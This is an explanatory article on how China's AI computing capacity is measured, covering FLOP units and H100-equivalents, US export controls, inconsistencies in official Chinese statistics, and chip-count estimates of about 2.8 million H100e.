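# How much computing capacity China has, and the largest computations run on it

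## How computing capacity and the size of a computation are measured

China has the world's second-largest stock of computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI), after the United States. It consists mainly of specialised processors, known as GPUs or AI accelerators, installed by the thousand in data centres. Companies use these chips to produce AI models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Some of the chips come from the American company Nvidia and others from Chinese makers, the largest of which is Huawei.

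Nobody outside China can count these chips directly. The Chinese government publishes a national total but no breakdown, few companies disclose what they own, and some of the chips entered the country illegally. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence such as chip sales, customs records, satellite images and how much work Chinese AI services perform. Their results differ partly because they use different units and definitions.

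### Speed and size

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or a whole machine, while the total number of FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training one model. Large machines reach speeds measured in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) or EFLOPS (10^18).

To get from speed to size, multiply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

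Utilisation here means the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them have a combined peak of 9.9 EFLOPS. If they run for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at an assumed utilisation of 40%, they perform about 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips could do the same computation in 60 days.

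A large national stock of chips does not guarantee a large training run. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910-series chips in 2025. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that these chips could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, a thousand times the run in the example. They still doubted that the chips would be enough to train a leading model, because dozens of developers would share them, inference would take up many, and large clusters of Huawei chips had a record of poor utilisation.

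### Precision, peak speed and achieved speed

Every speed figure applies to a particular precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, which give about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits, which give about three. The size of the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. FP64 has 53 significant binary digits and FP16 has 11, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times as much circuitry. Each FP64 number also takes four times as much memory.

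Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) because rounding errors build up over a long chain of steps. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so designers of AI chips give most of the silicon to low-precision arithmetic and little to FP64. A machine built from such chips can have a modest FP64 speed and a 16-bit (FP16) speed many times higher. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by an FP64 benchmark, while the Chinese government now states its national AI total at FP16, so the two kinds of figure cannot sensibly be ranked together.

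Going from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the speed again. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods note for Epoch AI's chip database, lists Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, depending on the variant, and 560 to 800 trillion at 8 bits. The 8-bit figures are for INT8, a format for whole numbers, so they strictly don't count floating-point operations, but the industry quotes them alongside FP8 figures. A data centre can therefore double its headline figure with the same chips by quoting its speed at 8 bits instead of 16.

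All these ratings are peaks, which assume that every arithmetic unit works in every cycle. In tests by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, the H100 reached 700 to 750 trillion operations per second on large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI work, or 70–75% of its peak. There is less evidence for Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman apply that share to the H100's peak and get 593 trillion, about 80% of the 910C's peak of 752 trillion. But if DeepSeek compared the speeds the two chips achieved, the result would be 420 to 450 trillion, under 60% of the 910C's peak. A full training run usually achieves less than such tests, since chips also wait for data from one another and stop when parts fail.

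### The H100-equivalent

Adding up the capacity of different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed divided by that of an H100 at the same precision. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, as does *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip count from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 989 trillion gives 0.15 H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C, so You et al. assume that it doubles its 16-bit speed, as the 910B does, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. That is 0.76 to 0.81 of the H100's 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion, and ChinaTalk's count implies a ratio of 0.77. A press report of "100,000 AI chips" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing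 the model, since 100,000 H20s amount to 15,000 H100e and 100,000 Ascend 910Cs to 77,000.

The table lists the chips that matter most for China. The speeds come from Blablová and Rahman and from You and colleagues, except those of the H800 and the H20, which are calculated from their ratios to the H100. The H100e values come from ChinaTalk.

| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
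|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 989 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752–800 | 0.77 |

Even these ratios are approximate. Using the B200's 16-bit speed would give 2.3 instead of 2.5, and the ratio for the 910B ranges from 0.28 to 0.40 depending on the variant.

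The unit's larger weakness is that it measures only arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters at least as much for inference. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip must read each of the model's active parameters (numbers set during training) and perform about two operations with it. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second and perform 989 trillion operations a second, so it could perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it serves a single user, its arithmetic units wait for memory more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many users' requests in one batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, but memory often remains the limit.

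Nvidia's H20 is slow at arithmetic but has unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, although it counts as only 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). A stock with many H20s can therefore serve far more users than a stock of H100s with the same H100e total.

For training, H100e tends instead to overstate the capacity of chips with slower links. A large run splits the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters. Nvidia's H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links, and it still counts as a full H100e. Nvidia's own link technology moves up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 64 for the common standard that Blablová and Rahman list for the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since built a faster network for its large CloudMatrix 384 system,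 but in mid-2025 that network still had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

Software widens the gap further. CANN, Huawei's programming framework, appeared twelve years after Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, and developers described it as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman say that many Chinese teams in 2025 ran inference on Huawei chips and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Two stocks of chips with the same H100e total may therefore differ a good deal in the largest model they can train.

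### Which chips to count

"China's capacity" can refer to three sets of chips. Located capacity is the chips in China. Owned capacity is the chips that belong to Chinese companies, wherever they are. Accessible capacity is all the chips those companies can use, including chips they rent in foreign data centres. A server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud provider counts only as accessible capacity. If the company buys the server, it also counts as owned capacity, but still not as located capacity.

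Counting remote access to chips abroad has a large effect on the total. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and more than a third of that median is remote access to chips abroad. Using the median as the capacity of data centres in China would overstate their capacity by more than half.

Chips that have been sold may also not be in use. Estimates from sales count chips produced and sold, but months can pass before a data centre switches them on, as You and colleagues point out for the American maker AMD. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out. In an extreme case in November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow them into the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026),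 a Reuters story. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so these chips would equal about 600,000 H100e. That is about a fifth of ChinaTalk's median, which left out pending H200 orders.

Installed chips may stand idle. "Utilisation" can mean the share of chips that are switched on, the share of those that have work, or the share of peak speed that the working chips reach. Multiplying the three gives the share of its rated speed that a data centre delivers. If 80% of the chips are on, 60% of those have work, and the working chips reach 35% of their peak, the centre delivers about 17% of its rated speed. An operator could truthfully quote any of these four figures as its utilisation.

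### US export controls and China's import limits

The mix of chips in China largely results from American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. According to ChinaTalk, the limits combined arithmetic speed with network bandwidth and blocked the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had lower network bandwidth but almost the same arithmetic speed. In October 2023 BIS barred those chips too, with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet them.

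In April 2025 the US government also halted exports of the H20 by requiring a licence. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed this three months later, assuring Nvidia that shipments could resume. But ChinaTalk's count of H20 sales ends in April.

President Trump said in 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing H200 export applications one by one, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

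AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports to China had so far been "minimal". By then the Chinese government was also restricting imports because it wanted companies to depend less on American technology. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials might admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, while steering inference to Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August under case-by-case import licences. The United States had apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). China's import policy was thus pushing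 its companies to own computing capacity outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

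The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. You et al. put the price of an H100 above $20,000. If an H200 costs at least as much, $2.4 billion would buy at most 120,000 of them, a fifth of the reported 600,000. Earlier licensed sales are unlikely to explain the difference if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Resellers may have supplied the rest, Nvidia may have booked some sales under other countries, or the stockpile figure may be wrong. That figure comes from two unnamed people and deserves less weight than Nvidia's accounts.

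The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule aimed at rented capacity, which took effect on 19 November. Earlier controls had dealt mainly with chip shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, with linked sites counted together. Data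 centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Accessible capacity could therefore shrink in early 2027 while located capacity stays the same, and estimates made before the rule may soon be out of date. Washington has been less willing to tighten controls on direct sales. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent said this about Nvidia's older chips a day or so after the rule came into force. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, remains under export control. Some of the company's chips still reach China. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing*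 (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were bringing in computers that contain them.

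## What China's official statistics count

The Chinese government announces the country's intelligent computing capacity several times a year. The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). If this is the sum of the chips' ordinary 16-bit peak speeds, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Reported capacity rose eightfold within three months, apparently because officials changed the unit in early 2025.

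### Who publishes the figures and how they collect them

Most of the official figures on computing capacity come from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, also publishes statistical reports on computing capacity. A separate agency, the National Data Administration (NDA), issues its own totals. According to *More Than Meets the AI*, Hanso's (2025) analysis of China's data centre strategy, the NDA began work in 2023 and coordinates much of the "East Data, West Computing" programme. Under this programme, China is building data centres in eight hub regions, several of them in the west, where renewable power is plentiful.

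CAICT described its early method in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). It divided computing power into basic capacity (ordinary servers), intelligent capacity (AI accelerators) and supercomputing. To estimate the world's intelligent capacity, it multiplied the number of accelerators shipped each year by their average speed and added up the results for the last six years, the usual service life of a server. It did the same for ordinary servers and took its supercomputer data mainly from the TOP500 list. It left out personal computers, phones and small local devices, and its figures for China excluded Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

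CAICT put China's computing capacity of all kinds at 135 EFLOPS in 2020. If CAICT used its global method for China too, the early official figures were estimates based on sales rather than counts of the equipment in data centres.

Officials have since begun to monitor facilities directly. In July 2026, Xie Cun, head of the MIIT's communications bureau, said the ministry was building an automated monitoring system on its China Computing Power Platform (Xinhua, 2026). Ten provinces had connected to the platform by early September 2025, according to gmt8press' short news item *As of the end of June this year, the scale of China's* (2025). A year later, the ministry announced that it was coordinating monitoring nationwide.

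The NDA's own monitoring platform covered 1,129 facilities at the time of the agency's annual report for 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The platform could assign work to 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the national total.

By the end of July 2026, the NDA was monitoring 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS it reported nationwide, or 59%. These figures come from *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), a Xinhua report on an NDA official's speech. The official gave no source for the other 1,000 EFLOPS, which would equal about a million H100s. Local governments or companies may have reported this capacity, or the agency may have estimated it.

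It is also unclear how much of the capacity that large internet companies build for their own use is included in the total. CAICT defines AI computing infrastructure as public infrastructure that provides computing services. The government's plan for connecting computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, likewise covers the "public" capacity of leading companies. A cluster that ByteDance uses only to train its own models might fall outside both. The agencies describe the total as capacity in China, so it presumably counts capacity by location.

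### The published figures

The table gives the main official figures in EFLOPS. The 2020 figure for intelligent capacity is derived from CAICT's statement that this capacity made up more than 40% of the total.

| Date | Published by | Total capacity | Intelligent capacity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CAICT | 135 | over 54 | FP32 |
| End of 2024 | MIIT | 280 | 90 | not stated, probably FP32 |
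| March 2025 | MIIT | unclear | 748 | not stated, probably FP16 |
| June 2025 | MIIT, CAICT | – | 788 | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | NDA | – | 1,590 | FP16 |
| March 2026 | MIIT | – | 1,882 | not stated, probably FP16 |
| June 2026 | MIIT | – | 2,185 | FP16 |
| July 2026 | NDA | – | 2,450 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | MIIT | – | 2,592 | not stated, probably FP16 |
| 2030 (target) | MIIT | – | 9,800 | not stated, probably FP16 |

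The figures for the end of 2024 come from China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025), and the March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). CAICT's report on AI infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), marks the June 2025 figure as FP16. 高 (2026) reported in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* that the NDA used the same precision for the end of 2025.

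The two agencies' figures don't quite match. They were almost the same in August 2025, when the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, gave 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), and the MIIT gave 788. But for the end of June 2026, the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 EFLOPS, 10% more than the MIIT's 2,185. The only source for his figure is a minor outlet, Internet Info Agency (2026), but the growth he reported since the end of 2025, 50.9%, is exactly the increase from the NDA's figure of 1,590 to 2,400.

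This difference affects growth rates. The MIIT's 146% increase implies that China had about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Reaching the NDA's figure of 1,590 in December would have meant adding 536 EFLOPS in one quarter, more than in any quarter since. If the NDA's count was already 10% higher than the MIIT's by then, the MIIT's December figure would have been about 1,450 and the increase about 400, similar to those in later quarters. Calculating growth from one agency's figures is therefore safer.

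China also had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2025. From this count, we can conclude only that they hold more than 520,000 chips in total. The state-owned operator China Mobile has a cluster in Harbin rated at 6.93 EFLOPS, which CAICT called the largest single AI cluster of any telecoms operator in the world. If all 52 facilities were that size, they would hold 360 EFLOPS, or 14% of the national total. The rest of the national total would have to be in much larger sites or in many smaller ones.

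### Why the figure jumped from 90 to 748 EFLOPS

Intelligent capacity rose from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 in March 2025, according to the MIIT's figures. Sales of new chips can't account for the increase. The market research firm IDC, which CAICT cites, counted somewhat over 2.7 million AI accelerators sold in China in all of 2024, an average of about 675,000 a quarter. For one quarter's sales to add 658 EFLOPS, each chip would have needed a 16-bit speed of about 975 trillion operations per second, which is almost that of an H100 and far above the H20's 148 trillion.

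A change of unit is much more likely. CAICT stated its 2020 figures in FP32 (32-bit numbers), and Hanso also gives the government's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS in FP32. By June 2025 CAICT was using FP16. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025), which reported the figure of 748, mentioned neither a precision nor a change of method.

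If this explanation is right, the size of the jump should roughly match the ratio of the chips' FP16 speed to their FP32 speed. The older figures rose from 76 to 90 EFLOPS between mid-2024 and the end of the year. At that pace they would have reached about 98 by March 2025, so 748 is 7.6 times the expected value. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16, a ratio of 16. The ratio is about 15 for the H100 and 3.4 for the H20. If A100s and H100s made up a third of the FP32 capacity and H20s the rest, the change of unit would multiply the total by about 7.5.

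The actual mix is unknown, so this only shows that the new unit could account for the whole jump. CAICT states in its notes that it converted AI capacity to FP32, but it doesn't give the conversion factor. If it halved the 16-bit speed, 98 EFLOPS at FP32 would be only about 200 at FP16. The other 550 EFLOPS would have to come from facilities or chips that the older figures left out.

IDC's figures show no such jump. Huanqiu's *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号* reports that IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1% in a year. The MIIT's figure of 748 EFLOPS for March 2025 is only 3% higher. Most of the apparent growth therefore happened earlier, and the ministry may have adopted a method close to IDC's.

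The older figures also have a break. CAICT counted over 54 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity in China in 2020. A news agency report, *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024), gives 76 EFLOPS for mid-2024, up 65% in a year. That implies about 46 EFLOPS in mid-2023, less than in 2020. China was buying AI chips throughout this period, so the scope or the conversion probably changed at least once before 2025. Growth rates that span 2020 to 2026 are therefore meaningless.

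### What "35% of the total" can mean

People's Posts and Telecommunications News also wrote that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of China's total computing power. That would put the total at about 2,140 EFLOPS, compared with 280 three months earlier. Ordinary servers and supercomputers would account for nearly 1,400 of this, although they had only 190 at the end of 2024. Counting at a lower precision can't explain the difference, because ordinary processors gain much less speed from it than AI chips do. Even if they all ran twice as fast at FP16, they would reach only 380 EFLOPS.

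The share probably belongs to the older series. Intelligent capacity made up 32% of the total at the end of 2024 and was growing faster than the rest, so it could have been close to 35% by March. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other bodies, also set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS in total, 35% of it intelligent. Someone may have attached either the old share or the target to the new figure.

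In the new unit, intelligent capacity's share would be much higher. If other capacity were 190 to 380 EFLOPS, 748 EFLOPS would be 66–80% of the total. The eight hubs reported a share of 80.8% for the same quarter. So when a publisher doesn't state the unit, an intelligent share of about a third suggests the old unit, and three quarters or more suggests FP16.

### Provincial and city figures

The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the province 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. It doesn't state the precision, but intelligent computing's 74% share suggests FP16. If the intelligent computing figure were in FP32, converting it to FP16 with the factor of 7.5 would give Jiangsu about 490 EFLOPS, or 31% of the national total, which is implausible.

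Even so, Jiangsu's 65.51 EFLOPS looks low. It is only 4% of the NDA's national total of 1,590 EFLOPS. The average for the 31 provinces and equivalent regions of mainland China would be 51, so a province "at the forefront nationwide" would be only slightly above average. Perhaps the provincial report covers fewer facilities than the national total, or the national total includes estimates that no province reports. Jiangsu's high rank may also be due more to other kinds of computing or to its networks.

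CAICT's 2025 report gives figures for three large cities. Beijing had more than 33 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity after additions in 2024, and Shanghai had 100 EFLOPS in July 2025. Shanghai's figure is higher than the 90 EFLOPS the MIIT reported for the whole country seven months earlier, so it must use the newer unit or a wider scope. Shenzhen's figure, over 62 EFLOPS in March 2025, includes capacity still under construction.

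The hub figures are harder to reconcile with the national ones. In early 2025 the NDA put the eight hubs' total capacity at 215.5 EFLOPS, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent capacity. That is nearly twice the last national figure in the old unit but only 23% of the 748 EFLOPS figure. According to the NDA, the hubs and three newer zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply had over 85% of national capacity by July 2026.

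Construction alone is unlikely to have raised the hubs' share that much. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen all lie in hub regions, and their figures add up to 195 EFLOPS, more than the 174 for all eight hubs. The earlier figure may have covered only designated data-centre clusters in the regions, and the later one may have covered the whole regions. In that case, comparing the two would greatly exaggerate how much capacity has moved to the hubs.

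### Converting the official total to H100s

At FP16, one EFLOPS equals about 1,011 H100s, so the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 equal 1.61 million H100e, and the 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026 equal 2.62 million. The conversion assumes that facilities report dense peaks, meaning a chip's top speed when it performs every multiplication.

Recent Nvidia chips also have a sparse peak, which is twice as high because the chip can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four weights in a model are zero. Nvidia prints this figure prominently in its data sheets, but most AI work can't run at that speed. An operator who reported the sparse peak or the 8-bit speed would double the facility's stated capacity.

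Huawei's equipment offers a partial check. People's Posts and Telecommunications News rates the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a system of 384 Ascend chips, at 300 PFLOPS. An Ascend 910C performs 752 to 800 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so 384 of them reach 289 to 307 PFLOPS, which shows that the newspaper's figure is a dense 16-bit rating. The Nvidia chips, which are probably a large part of the total, can't be checked this way.

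Many older chips have too little memory, or too slow a connection to other chips, for today's large models. The conversion to H100e allows for their lower speed but not for these limits. An A100 adds 0.32 H100e to the total, and a V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, adds about 0.13. CAICT's 2021 method kept every chip in the total for six years at its full rated speed. If the agencies still do this, part of the total is of little use for advanced AI.

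Some of the capacity may not be running yet. In its 2025 report, CAICT says that the racks it counts are "in use" but doesn't say this of the AI chips, and the NDA refers to capacity that operators have "built". The official utilisation rate of 71.4% refers to space in racks, so it doesn't show how much of the computing capacity is running.

The next table shows how much each of these problems could matter. The shares of one half and one fifth are only illustrations, because no published data can be used to estimate the real shares.

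| Assumption | End of 2025 (1,590 EFLOPS) | September 2026 (2,592 EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings are dense FP16 peaks | 1.61 million H100e | 2.62 million H100e |
| One fifth is outdated or not yet running | 1.29 million | 2.10 million |
| Half of the total consists of sparse or 8-bit ratings | 1.21 million | 1.97 million |
| Half is sparse or 8-bit, and one fifth is outdated or not running | 0.96 million | 1.57 million |
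| The whole total consists of sparse ratings | 0.80 million | 1.31 million |

The last case is unlikely, given the dense rating for Huawei's system. All the adjustments lower the result, so 2.6 million H100e is best read as an upper bound on the reported capacity. Any unreported chips would add to this figure.

### The claim of "dark compute"

After the MIIT announced 1,882 EFLOPS in April 2026, the South China Morning Post compared this figure with the capacity of the Chinese machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Its article, which ran in Malaysia's The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than its public reports indicate. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that the listed Chinese machines total about 0.31 EFLOPS.

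The list's figure is for FP64 arithmetic, while the ministry's is apparently for FP16. The list also gives measured speeds only for machines whose owners submitted results, while the ministry adds up the theoretical peaks of AI chips throughout the country. A similar ratio would appear in countries with no hidden computers. For example, a single data centre with 100,000 H100s has a 16-bit peak of 99 EFLOPS, 55 times the 1.8 EFLOPS of El Capitan, the American machine that led the list at the time.

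The article acknowledged that the figures were not directly comparable and estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 by the TOP500's standard, which amounts to dividing by 8 to 16. The estimate is probably still too high. A factor of about 16 suits the A100 and the H100, but the H20 performs only about one trillion FP64 operations per second, less than a hundredth of its 16-bit speed. Even a correct conversion would compare most of a country's AI chips with a small group of scientific machines.

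China probably has supercomputers that it keeps off the TOP500 list. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, told the newspaper in 2023 that the country had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The 1,882 EFLOPS total is a public figure that a vice-minister announced at a press conference, and it is not evidence of how large those machines are.

### Recent growth and the target for 2030

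The MIIT's figures imply that China added about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026, equivalent to 1.56 million H100s. Providing that much would take about two million Ascend 910Cs, five times Huawei's reported production target for 2025. Higher output from Huawei, chips from other Chinese makers and imports could account for some of the difference.

Better monitoring may also have raised the total, because facilities that already existed could have been counted for the first time as more provinces connected to the ministry's platform. The ministry doesn't seem to have corrected for this, since its 177% growth rate for June 2026 implies a total of 789 EFLOPS a year earlier, almost exactly the 788 it published at the time. IDC's estimate for 2024 was close to the official figure, but it forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025 and the NDA reported about 50% more. Chip purchases may have exceeded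 IDC's forecast, but a wider count could also explain the difference.

In September 2026 the MIIT published its plan for the information and communications sector for 2026 to 2030. The plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity by the end of 2030 and projects 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure, which includes more than AI chips, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The plan also provides for clusters of 10,000 chips and sites with 100,000 or more, according to a Russian summary, ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026).

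The target equals 9.9 million H100s at dense FP16. To reach it, capacity would have to grow by only 37% a year from September 2026, compared with 146% in the previous year. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it reported for the third quarter of 2026, it would reach the target in early 2031, a few months late. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute, expects a similar total of nearly 10,000 EFLOPS and thinks that 85% of it will serve inference.

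### Reasons to report too much or too little

Local governments have several reasons to report high figures. The 2023 action plan set numerical targets and promised further editions of a national index of computing power. Jiangsu's government advertises its second place in that index. Cities also use public money to compete for data centres. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers subsidies for computing and electricity and has set up a two-billion-yuan industrial fund (张 and 徐, 2026). Where subsidies depend on a facility's size, its operator gains from quoting the highest speed on the data sheet.

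Because the national total counts rated speed, a centre with few customers adds as much to it as a busy one. CAICT found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, and it singled out centres built by local governments or state-owned companies as needing improvement. The action plan also gave local governments a reason to overstate how full their racks were, because it called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was occupied.

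Companies with foreign chips may prefer to underreport their computing capacity. An operator with smuggled Nvidia servers would risk exposing its supplier if it registered them by model. Since the Chinese government now wants companies to buy domestic chips, a company may also hesitate to show officials how many foreign ones it has. But direct evidence of underreporting is lacking, and an operator could register the speed of its chips without naming the make. A breakdown by chip model would let researchers compare the total with sales and import records, but neither agency has published one.

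## Estimates from chip sales and domestic chip production

Researchers can also estimate China's capacity by counting chips. They work out how many of each type Chinese customers have acquired, multiply each number by the chip's H100e ratio and add up the results. ChinaTalk used this method for its April 2026 total of 2.8 million H100e. About 1.8 million of that is in China, and Chinese companies use the other million abroad.

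### ChinaTalk's count

Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue, and dividing it by the price of a chip gives a rough estimate of how many they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, combines company accounts with analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, the results can also be checked against chip counts the company has disclosed.

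Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so researchers can assign their sales to China with some confidence. It sold the A100 worldwide, so China's share of those sales is much less certain. For the smaller Chinese chipmakers, ChinaTalk relies on the companies' own reports. It expects the estimates to improve when those that plan to go public publish their prospectuses.

The table rounds ChinaTalk's figures.

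| Chips | Number | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,400 | |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,200 | |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,400 | |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 | |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 | |
| **Legal imports** | **1,966,000** | **463,000** | **395,000–570,000** |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 | |
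| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | |
| **Domestic chips** | **2,445,000** | **904,000** | **560,000–1,100,000** |
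| **Smuggled chips** | – | **452,000** | **193,500–1,345,000** |
| **Capacity used abroad** | – | **1,026,000** | **600,000–1,800,000** |
| **Total** | – | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

H20s make up three quarters of the legally imported chips but provide less than half of those chips' total H100e. Huawei's chips account for 78% of the H100e from domestic chips. The other Chinese makers have sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but theirs average only 0.17 H100e each.

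The entry for AMD's MI308X looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts it at 0.66 H100e, more than four times the H20's ratio. At the H20's ratio, the 32,500 chips would amount to less than 5,000 H100e, and the total for legal imports would fall by less than 4%.

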